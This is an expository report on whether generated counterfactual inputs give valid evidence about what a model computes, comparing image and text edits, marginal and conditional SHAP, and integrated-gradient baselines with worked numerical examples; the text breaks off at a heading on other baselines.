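# Do generated counterfactual inputs give valid evidence about what a model computes?

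## What a counterfactual input is meant to show

A counterfactual input is a copy of a machine-learning model's input that an investigator has altered to see how the output changes. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, then approves the same application when the investigator enters a higher income. The investigator has learned something about how the model treats income without examining its internal values. This is useful because a modern neural network can hold millions of interacting internal values, and nobody can tell from a printout of them why it gave one answer rather than another. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects this reasoning with the much older "method of difference" of the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who looked for causes by comparing cases that agree in every circumstance except one.

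Changing one feature of an input and nothing else is harder in images and text than in tables. In a table of loan applications, an investigator can change one number and leave the rest alone. But adding glasses to a face in a photograph or changing the tone of a review means changing thousands of pixels or many words in a coordinated way. Investigators therefore often use a second model, the generator, to make the change. The generator may be an image generator or a language model. Let $f$ be the model whose behaviour the investigator wants to explain, $x$ the original input, and $x'$ the altered version that the generator returns. The investigator sees $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, but can't tell from those two outputs alone how much of the difference comes from the way $f$ treats the intended change and how much from other changes the generator tends to make.

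### Removing, editing and searching

Some investigators score the parts of an input by taking parts away. Covert and colleagues found 26 published methods that work like this. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they measure, and how they turn the changes into a score. An attribution is the number a method gives each feature for its share in one output.

Removing a feature is difficult because most models accept only complete inputs. An image classifier needs a value at every pixel, so the removed pixels must be replaced with other values. These values come from a baseline, which is a reference input, or a set of them, that represents the feature's absence. Researchers have used zeros, average grey, a blurred copy of the picture and values drawn from other data. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*,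 used a generative model to fill in plausible content based on the surrounding pixels. They objected that blur and random colour test how the classifier responds to images unlike those in its training data. This difference between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it now receives is called a distribution shift.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), for example, a classifier assigned a probability of 0.832 to the label "freight car" for a photograph of one. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey patch covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when the car was in plain view but parts of the background were greyed out. If these drops were read as attributions, the background would seem far more important than the car. Agarwal and Nguyen blame the unnatural look of the masked image. When they filled the same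 regions with an inpainter, a generative model that completes a hole in an image, the probability fell less, and it fell substantially only once the whole car was gone. Blurring, by contrast, can leave too much of the object behind. After Agarwal and Nguyen blurred out the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, a classifier still named 26.4% of the birds correctly.

Other researchers start with a human concept, such as glasses in a photo or tone in a review. They edit only that concept and compare outputs to estimate how much it matters to $f$. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a classifier to tell women from men on a deliberately skewed set of faces, where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. The classifier gave "woman" a probability of 0.88 for one photograph of a person in glasses and 0.40 for a generated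 version of the same face without glasses. For a classifier trained on a milder skew (60% and 40%), a similar edit to another face moved the output only from 0.94 to 0.92.

In a third group of methods, the investigator chooses the outcome first and then searches for a small change to the input that produces it. The result is called a counterfactual explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving these explanations to the people a decision affects. In their example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. The ideal explanation describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different.

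In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues require the altered input to stay close to the original, produce the desired outcome, and be plausible. With images, an unrestricted search over pixels easily meets the first two conditions by adding noise too faint for a human to notice. The result is an adversarial example, from which a reader learns very little. The search therefore needs a generator to restrict it to pictures that look real, though this is open to the objection that one black box is explaining another.

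Editing and searching can produce similar pairs of pictures, but they serve different purposes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes estimating the average effect of an attribute over many pairs from giving a counterfactual explanation, which is a minimal change that alters one output. The search selects $x'$ because it changes the output of $f$, so if the generator makes it easy to change the decision through an unintended feature, the search will tend to alter that feature.

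### The concept effect

The quantity that an edit should measure is the concept effect, the change in $f$'s output caused by changing one concept in the input. Let $x^*$ be the ideal edit of $x$: the same face, light, pose and background, with glasses now on the nose and nothing else different. The effect for this one input is

$$f(x^*) - f(x).$$

For the average effect Goyal and colleagues wrote

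$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=0)],$$

where $I$ is an image, $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is an average over the images that a process $g$ produces. The operator *do*, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, marks a value that somebody sets, as opposed to one that somebody merely observes.

One of their toy datasets illustrates the distinction. Each image holds one red or green bar, and the network has to report whether the bar is horizontal or vertical. They made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 10% of the vertical ones. Even so, repainting a bar while holding its position and width fixed did not change the trained network's prediction, so the concept effect of colour was zero. Yet the network's average output for red bars differed greatly from its average for green ones, because most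 red bars were horizontal. TCAV, an explanation method that works from such correlations, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

The average also depends on the starting inputs. Adding glasses to bare faces may give a different average from removing them from faces that have them, and Reber and colleagues advise choosing between the two based on the question.

"Nothing else different" is harder to define. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a concept while holding all the others fixed, and they note that this fails when concepts exclude one another. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define the individual effect differently. They fix the random influences behind a text, change one concept, and let its consequences follow. Under their definition, changing a job candidate's age can legitimately change the candidate's experience too, which the stricter definition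 would count as contamination. An investigator has to choose between these definitions before judging whether an edit is good. This report uses the stricter one, so "side change" below means anything an edit alters besides the intended concept.

### True effect and editing error

Nobody has $x^*$. The investigator has $x'$, and the measured change splits into two parts:

$$f(x') - f(x) = [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x') - f(x^*)].$$

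This equation holds by arithmetic, since $f(x^*)$ is added once and subtracted once. The first bracket is the concept effect. The second is the editing error, measured by how much it changes the output of the model under test. For language-model rewrites, Reber and colleagues write this second quantity as the score of the actual rewrite minus the score of the perfect one.

In an invented example, a classifier $f$ starts at 0, adds 0.05 if a face has glasses, and adds 0.10 if the face looks older. The investigator asks a generator to add glasses to a young face without them, but the generator also ages every face to which it adds glasses. The original face scores $f(x) = 0$, the same face with only glasses added would score $f(x^*) = 0.05$, and the generated face scores $f(x') = 0.15$. The investigator therefore reports an effect of 0.15 for glasses, when the true effect is 0.05. The other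 0.10 is a real effect on $f$, but it comes from age. An edit like this is confounded, meaning that its side changes also affect $f$'s output.

Repeating the test on ten thousand faces wouldn't remove this error. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, but this one has the same sign and size every time. The error can also make the measured effect too small. If the classifier *subtracted* 0.05 for an older look, the two effects would cancel and the investigator would conclude that $f$ ignores glasses. The measured effect is also zero, an error of −0.05, when the edit fails to add the glasses at all.

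How good $x'$ looks is therefore a poor guide to the size of the second bracket. If a generator changes the whole background and $f$ does not depend on backgrounds, the error is zero. But a slight change in skin texture that no reviewer notices could account for the entire result.

Researchers have found a pattern similar to the one in the example in real generators. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) describes glasses and age as entangled in face generators because old people are more likely than young people to wear glasses. *GANalyzer* (2023) describes the same pairing as usual for GANs (generative adversarial networks, a common type of image generator). In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a smile detector and found that their edits for heavy makeup sometimes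 also added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. They concluded that a large measured change could mean either that the detector responds to makeup or that it responds to some other difference between the two pictures.

Researchers can compute both brackets only when they control how the images are made. In one version of the bar dataset, 99% of horizontal bars and half of vertical bars were red, and the network did use colour. Goyal and colleagues repainted the bars exactly and found a true effect of 0.39. When they used their generator to recolour the existing images instead, they measured an effect of only 0.04, so editing error hid nearly all of the true effect. When they took both images of each pair from the generator, they measured 0.44. This probably worked better because any change the generator makes to every image then appears in both images of a pair and cancels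 out. Reber and colleagues later applied the same idea to text by rewriting twice. The generator was early and fairly weak, so these figures shouldn't be taken as typical of current systems, but they show that the measured effect can be far off even when the edit changes a very simple concept in nearly empty pictures.

### What the conclusion is about

Whether 0.15 is a mistake depends on what the investigator claims to have found, and at least three kinds of claim are in circulation.

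The claim may concern $f$ on every possible input. Any input then counts, however odd, because $f$ has a value everywhere. The freight-car result is a valid claim of this kind, since greying out that background does make the classifier's confidence collapse. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes a drawback of this approach, that it routinely tests combinations of features that never arise in practice.

Or the claim may be about how $f$ behaves on the inputs it will receive in use. Real railway photographs don't have grey holes, so the drop to 0.003 has little relevance here. For the glasses classifier, suppose that 60% of people who wear glasses look older, against 30% of those who don't. Wearers then score 0.11 on average and the rest 0.03. This gap of 0.08 correctly describes the difference between the two groups, but the effect of glasses on $f$ is still 0.05. The generator's 0.15 matches neither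 figure, because the generator makes *every* face look older.

Finally, the claim may concern the world that produced the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts an applicant who was refused a loan with a cancer biologist. The applicant needs to know what the bank's particular model responds to. The biologist trains a model to find out which genes govern the response to a drug, and would be happy to use another model that predicts as well. A gene that the model doesn't use, because it relies on a closely correlated one, may still affect the patient's response.

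Counterfactual inputs are much weaker evidence for claims about the world than for claims about the model. Wachter and colleagues compare their explanations to statements about a person's beliefs, which need not reflect reality; their example is somebody who trusts Capricorns more. Practical advice also depends on claims about the world. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) points out that when a person acts to change one feature, others that depend on it may change too. An applicant who reaches £45,000 by taking a new job now has a short employment record, so the bank's model may refuse again even though the original statement about $f$ was true.

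### Whose biases can enter

The investigator is looking for the biases of the model under test, such as the learned link between glasses and "woman", but the generator has biases too. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports edits on CelebA, a set of labelled celebrity photographs. An edit towards "male" removed makeup but kept long hair, because the set contains enough long-haired men. The method also suppressed edits that went against the correlations in its training data. A rival method made such edits, pasting facial hair onto women's faces.

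The wording of an edit is also a choice. Reber and colleagues observe that asking a language model to make an answer "more helpful" is a different intervention from asking it to do so by adding relevant information, though an investigator might describe both as changes in helpfulness. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats every text edit as a change to both the concept and its wording. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers, while paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrase comparison, the effect of swapping gender would look like evidence of gender bias.

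The method relies on labels both to make the edits and to check them. Denton and colleagues used human annotations to find the direction in the generator's internal space that separated faces with a given label from faces without it, and edited faces along that direction. The annotators had to answer yes or no on matters of degree, such as youth, so the edits depend on where they drew the line. Someone must then judge whether each edit changed what it should and nothing more. Denton and colleagues wanted human raters to do this, to distinguish bias in the classifier from bias in the generator or the annotations. A model would be cheaper than human raters, but if it learned from the same photographs as the generator, it may also have learned to associate glasses with age. It could then accept an edit that adds glasses and also ages the face.

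## Theory of SHAP: what stands in for a missing feature

An attribution can depend on what replaces a removed feature, even in a two-column table, where no image or text has to be generated. Much of the argument about this concerns SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used method that divides one model output among the features. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017, using a rule from game theory to divide the output. That rule does not define what it means for a feature to be missing, and researchers still disagree about the definition.

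### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Suppose somebody knows, for every group $S$ of players, the amount $v(S)$ that the group would earn without the others. Let the players join one at a time in a random order, and pay each of them whatever their arrival adds. A player's Shapley value is their average pay over all possible orders:

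$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ players. The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of $S$, and nobody else, arrive before player $i$. With two players there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12\,[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})],$$

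and swapping the players gives $\phi_2$.

The Shapley value is the only division with all four properties that Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) list in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. The shares add up to everything the team earns beyond $v(\emptyset)$. Two players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If the team plays two games, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in the two. An exact calculation has to cover all $2^n$ groups, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten players, so SHAP software often samples groups instead.

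To explain a model, SHAP treats the features as players and the output as their earnings. The value $v(S)$ then has to mean the output when only the features in $S$ are known, but a model that takes ten numbers can't run on four. Someone therefore has to choose how to define $v$ before Shapley's theorem applies.

### Three choices, one small example

Let $x_S$ be the known part of the input, $\bar S$ the set of missing features, and $X$ a random input from the data. The simplest choice copies the missing features from one reference input $x'$. This is single-baseline SHAP:

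$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal SHAP draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

Conditional SHAP averages only over values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The last two agree if the features are independent of one another, which they rarely are in real data.

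Suppose a form has two boxes, and half of all applicants tick both while the other half tick neither. Let 1 stand for a tick and 0 for a blank. The model's output is just the first box, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the input to explain is $(1,1)$. This example comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The values of $v$ are:

| Known boxes | Marginal | Conditional |
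|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first only | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ in one row. When only the second box is known, marginal SHAP fills in the first from a random form, which has a tick half the time. Conditional SHAP uses the fact that a tick in the second box always comes with a tick in the first. For marginal SHAP, the formula then gives

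$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0,$$

and for conditional SHAP

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25.$$

So marginal SHAP gives all the credit to the box that the model reads, and conditional SHAP divides it equally between the two.

Single-baseline SHAP gives $(1, 0)$ if the baseline is the blank form $(0,0)$, and $(0,0)$ if the baseline is $(1,1)$, because a feature that already equals its baseline value can't change the output. The average of these two answers is $(0.5, 0)$, the marginal result. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) show in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that, in general, marginal SHAP is the average of single-baseline attributions over a set of baselines. The choice of set therefore determines what the input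 is compared with. They explained a mortality model's output for a 74-year-old man, first against the general population and then against older men only. In the second comparison his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more.

### Changing the model where no data lie

Let $g$ be a model that equals $f$ everywhere except at $(1,0)$, where $g(1,0) = f(1,0) + 10 = 11$. No applicant ever submits the form $(1,0)$, so $f$ and $g$ give every applicant the same result.

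Marginal SHAP nevertheless runs the model on $(1,0)$. When only the first box is known, a random form supplies a blank second box half the time, so $v(\{1\}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 11 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 6$. The other three values stay as they were, and

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(6-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-0.5) = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-6) = -2.5.$$

Conditional SHAP never runs the model on $(1,0)$, so its answer is still $(0.25, 0.25)$.

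People who prefer conditional SHAP can object that both the 3 and the −2.5 come from an output no applicant will ever receive. A defender of marginal SHAP can reply that $g$ does depend on the second box. If someone clears that box on the form $(1,1)$, the output jumps from 1 to 11, so the tick holds the output down and deserves a negative share. On this view conditional SHAP is wrong about both models, because it gives the same 0.25 to a box that $f$ ignores and to a box that can change $g$'s output by 10. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but the defender of marginal SHAP is making a claim about the model on every possible input, while those who prefer conditional SHAP are making one about the model on the inputs it will meet.

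### Setting a feature or observing it

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal SHAP with a causal argument. If someone observes that the second box has a tick, they learn something about the first box. If someone *sets* the second box to 1, the first box stays as it was. An attribution should measure what each input does to the output, they argue, so the calculation should set the known features and leave the others with their natural distribution. In Pearl's notation,

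$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal value function.

Janzing and colleagues handle the knock-on changes described earlier by distinguishing a property of a person from the number entered for it in the program. Taking a new job changes an applicant's employment record as well as their income, but typing in a higher income changes only the income field. The only causal knowledge the calculation requires is that a program's inputs cause its output.

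Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, found it hard to compute, and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal formula is the right one, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from bringing it closer to the conditional one. Their main evidence is that conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to the second box, which $f$ doesn't use. This doesn't break Shapley's rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because knowing the second box raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1. But a user who wants to know what $f$ responds to will wrongly take the 0.25 to mean that $f$ uses the second box.

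Their numerical tests add little to this. For a linear model, they take the true share of feature $j$ to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. They fitted small linear models to smartphone sensor data a thousand times and found that conditional SHAP often differed from this quantity. But marginal SHAP equals this quantity for linear models, so apart from sampling noise it could not have done worse than conditional SHAP.

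### Staying near the data

For Aas and colleagues, $v(S)$ is supposed to be the best guess at the output given only the features in $S$. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Somebody who sees a tick in the second box knows that the output is 1, and a guess of 0.5 ignores that knowledge. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports a related argument that only the conditional version agrees with the standard axioms of probability.

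The difference can be large in practice. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk most according to their conditional estimate but lowered it most according to marginal SHAP. Nobody knows the true values in this example. Aas and colleagues also ran simulations with known true values, but they defined those as the exact conditional values, much as Janzing and colleagues defined theirs to match the marginal ones. Neither set of experiments can therefore settle which definition is better.

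Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer evidence that depends less on the definition. The "data manifold" is the region of possible inputs where real data lie. Marginal SHAP leaves it by splicing, or combining some features of one record with the rest of another, and the resulting distribution shift can make a model behave erratically. Frye and colleagues made 20-feature records in which all features normally agree, up to some noise, and planted outliers whose first five features disagree with the rest. A detector found every outlier. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not receive the five largest shares. Marginal SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional SHAP was wrong far less often. The detector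 could have found every outlier without relying on all five features, so the planted answer may not describe it exactly. The reason for marginal SHAP's failure is still convincing, because splicing two ordinary records can itself produce an outlier whose features disagree.

They also showed how to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature. They trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the sex field was switched. The old and new networks had the same accuracy and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The new network's marginal SHAP value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks.

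The two-box form shows how this is possible. Suppose the second box records sex and the first records something that always goes with it. A model that uses the second box then makes the same decision about each applicant as a model that uses the first. Marginal SHAP nevertheless gives sex 0.5 for the model that uses it and 0 for the other, while conditional SHAP gives it 0.25 for both. An auditor who cares about how the decisions fall on men and women has reason to prefer the conditional values, but can't use them to tell which box the model uses.

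### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of SHAP version should depend on the question being asked, and they tested this on the bank and biology cases described earlier. For the bank, they trained a linear model of default risk on loan records. They then moved each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, starting with the feature that SHAP ranked highest. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because marginal SHAP ranks a linear model's features by how much the prediction changes when each one is moved to its average, which is what the test does.

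Their gene experiment is more informative, because its right answer depends on neither definition. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP did, because it shared credit with the dropped ones. But when they fitted an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal SHAP recovered the 40 genes about as well as conditional SHAP had with the lasso. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the world may therefore do better to change the model than to change the version of SHAP.

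Conditional SHAP also depends on which features the investigator includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit even though it was not an input to the model, and the other features received less. They suggest using this to detect a model that relies on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlates, though they admit that a plain correlation analysis could also detect this.

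Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) criticize both versions in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. They show that conditional SHAP can give strange results when data are sparse. Suppose no two applicants share a value for any feature. Any single feature then identifies one record, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and after averaging over the orders every feature gets the same share, whatever the model does. Their second criticism also applies to marginal SHAP. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, with two independent features that are each either 1 or 2. At the input $(2,2)$ the features have equal values and play equal roles, but the one that is usually 2 gets the smaller share. Janzing and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because a value further from its average accounts for more of the output's distance from the average.

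Sundararajan and Najmi prove that single-baseline SHAP is the only method with a certain set of desirable properties. It avoids both problems, but someone has to choose the baseline, and in the two-box example changing the baseline alone moved the first feature's share from 1 to 0. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that dividing a payoff among players doesn't match what people want from an explanation. They advise against using Shapley values outside narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a flaw if each one answers a definite question.

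### When the distribution is an estimate

Conditional SHAP is hard to apply to real data because the conditional distribution is unknown, unlike in the two-box example, where we know which boxes go together. The investigator has to estimate the distribution and use that estimate to fill in the missing features, just as an image generator fills in a hole in a picture.

Suppose the estimate is slightly wrong: given a tick in one box, it fills the other with a tick only 90% of the time, although the right figure is 100%. For the altered model $g$, the value with only the first box known becomes $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 11 = 2$, and with only the second known it becomes $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 0.9$. Keeping the correct overall average of 0.5,

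$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-0.9) = 0.8, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-2) = -0.3.$$

The correct answer is $(0.25, 0.25)$. An estimator that errs one time in ten reintroduces the impossible input and gets even the sign of the second share wrong. As with image edits, the harm depends on the model being tested. For the original $f$, the same mistake does less harm, giving $(0.3, 0.2)$.

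The size of this error depends heavily on the estimator. Aas and colleagues tested several on ten skewed features and measured each one's average distance from the exact conditional values. Marginal SHAP was off by 1.182, an estimator that assumes a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution by 0.377, and their best estimator by 0.199. The best one used similar real records when up to three features were known and the Gaussian formula otherwise.

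Frye and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses a record into a few numbers and rebuilds a complete record from them. They also trained a surrogate, a network that predicts the output of $f$ directly from a partial input. In survey data about drug use, the features were simple enough to compute the best achievable squared error, 0.0436. Splicing had an error of 0.0634, the generative model 0.0536 and the surrogate 0.0441. The generative model therefore removed only about half of the avoidable error, while the surrogate removed nearly all of it. However, the investigator must train a new surrogate for every model under test, whereas one generative model works for all of them.

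Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) criticise both approaches in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. The autoencoder rebuilds the whole record, so it can alter features that should stay fixed, as image editors also do. If the surrogate network is flexible enough and fits its training data perfectly, it will learn the average over exactly matching records, which again produces the equal shares that Sundararajan and Najmi described. The drug-use result shows that this need not happen, but that data set had only ten yes/no features, so matching records were plentiful.

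*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) gives a bound on the effect of such errors on a feature's importance over a whole data set, rather than for one input. Gnasso proves that a wrong assumption about how the features depend on each other shifts this importance by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assumed dependence is from the true one. In a simulation, two features moved together most closely at low values, a pattern that the Gaussian estimator can't represent. The 95% confidence intervals for these features then contained the true importance only 80% and 88% of the time. Even when the assumption was correct, the figures were only 73% and 68% at a correlation of 0.9, and more data didn't help. Strongly correlated features are also the ones for which the choice between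 marginal and conditional SHAP matters most.

### Weighting or restricting the inputs

Some researchers have looked for a middle way: set the features, as Janzing and colleagues advise, but discount inputs that hardly ever occur. Yeh and colleagues multiply the output by the probability density $p$ of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

In the two-box example with baseline $(0,0)$, the impossible inputs have probability zero, so the added 10 disappears and both $f$ and $g$ get shares of $(0.25, 0.25)$. These shares add up to only 0.5, although the output rises by 1 between the baseline and the input, because the method divides up $f$ times $p$ rather than $f$.

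Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, show how badly this can mislead. Their example has two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, which depends only on the first. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model, so their product depends only on the second feature. In the version of the method that averages over many baselines, the only feature the model uses therefore gets a share of zero.

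Their own method, ManifoldShap, leaves the output alone and restricts the inputs to a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of plausible ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in \mathcal{Z}].$$

Nobody can then disguise a model by changing its behaviour outside $\mathcal{Z}$. Taufiq and colleagues had in mind an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature such as race. They altered the models only on unrealistic inputs, so that marginal SHAP gave that feature no credit.

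Whether ManifoldShap gives credit to a feature that the model ignores depends on where the region $\mathcal{Z}$ ends. If $\mathcal{Z}$ contains only the two possible forms, setting the second box to 1 leaves $(1,1)$ as the only permitted input, and the attribution is $(0.25, 0.25)$ again, with half the credit going to a box that $f$ ignores. If the boxes instead disagree on 10% of forms, the investigator has to decide whether those forms are plausible. Including them gives the marginal attribution, $(0.5, 0)$, and excluding them as too rare gives $(0.25, 0.25)$. In practice a trained classifier can draw this boundary, so another model's mistakes can affect the attribution.

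### How recent work frames the choice

Writers in 2025 and 2026 disagree on which version is standard. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that the marginal version dominates recent research and the most popular software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional version as standard and uses large pretrained models for tables to estimate it.

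Supporters of conditional SHAP still argue that marginal SHAP misleads. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) object in *shapr*, a guide to their software package, that marginal SHAP runs the model on implausible combinations of feature values, where its output has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that marginal and single-baseline SHAP overemphasise the model's formula and neglect the statistics of the data. In genetics, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) argues that an analysis that accounts for the direction of influence between features should also account for their correlation.

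Gnasso also works with the conditional version but describes the two as answers to different questions rather than calling the marginal one a mistake. In one simulation, the model was $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, and an unused feature $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The true conditional importance of $x_2$ was 1.28 and its true marginal importance was 0. Consistent with these values, the conditional analysis found $x_2$ significant in all 60 runs, and the marginal analysis found it significant in 5% of them, the rate expected by chance.

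Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential choice in this kind of attribution, and they ask researchers to report the assumptions behind their results. For conditional SHAP, those assumptions include how the researchers estimated the missing features.

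## Theory of integrated gradients: the choice of baseline, and what attributions cannot show

A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, too many for SHAP to go through every group of them. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, measures how the output responds as a baseline image, often a black one, gradually turns into the input. It doesn't use groups or estimate how features depend on one another, so it avoids the choice between marginal and conditional averages. But the result depends on which baseline the investigator picks and on the images in between.

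### From the baseline to the input

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a very small amount. An investigator who looks at the gradient only at the input can miss a feature that matters. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, repeat an example from the 2017 paper, in which the output equals $x$ up to $x=1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would drop to 0 if $x$ did. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient over the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies by the distance:

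$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ grows from 0 to 1, the point in the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance from baseline to input is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole output. The attributions of all the features add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, which is called completeness.

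The points along the line from the baseline to the input are counterfactual inputs too, and they may be impossible. Suppose two features are yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0, and compare $f = x_1x_2$ with $g = x_1x_2^2$. The two models agree on all four possible inputs. But at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for $f$ and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ for $g$, because the models differ at points such as $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which no pair of yes/no answers can produce. Single-baseline SHAP gives ½ to each feature in both models, since it evaluates them only at inputs where each feature is 0 or 1.

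### What "absent" means under each baseline

The model $f(x_1,x_2)=(1-x_1)\,x_2$ outputs 1 at the input $(0,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, only $x_2$ changes along the path. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $1-x_1=1$ throughout, so the attribution is $(0,1)$. With the baseline $(1,1)$, only $x_1$ changes, from 1 to 0. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $-x_2=-1$ throughout, so the attribution to $x_1$ is $(0-1)\cdot(-1)=1$, and the result is $(1,0)$.

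The model outputs 0 at both baselines, and both attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires. Both are calculated correctly, but one is relative to a baseline where $x_2$ is 0 and the other to a baseline where $x_1$ is 1. The model also outputs 0 at a third baseline, $(1,0)$, which gives each feature an attribution of ½.

The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ also explains a well-known problem with black baselines. A black pixel in the photograph has the same value in the baseline, so the factor is zero and the pixel gets no credit, however strongly the classifier responds to it. In a picture of a black cat on a white sofa, completely black fur gets no credit, even though the sofa can. With a white baseline, white pixels get no credit instead.

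Other baselines have their own blind spots:

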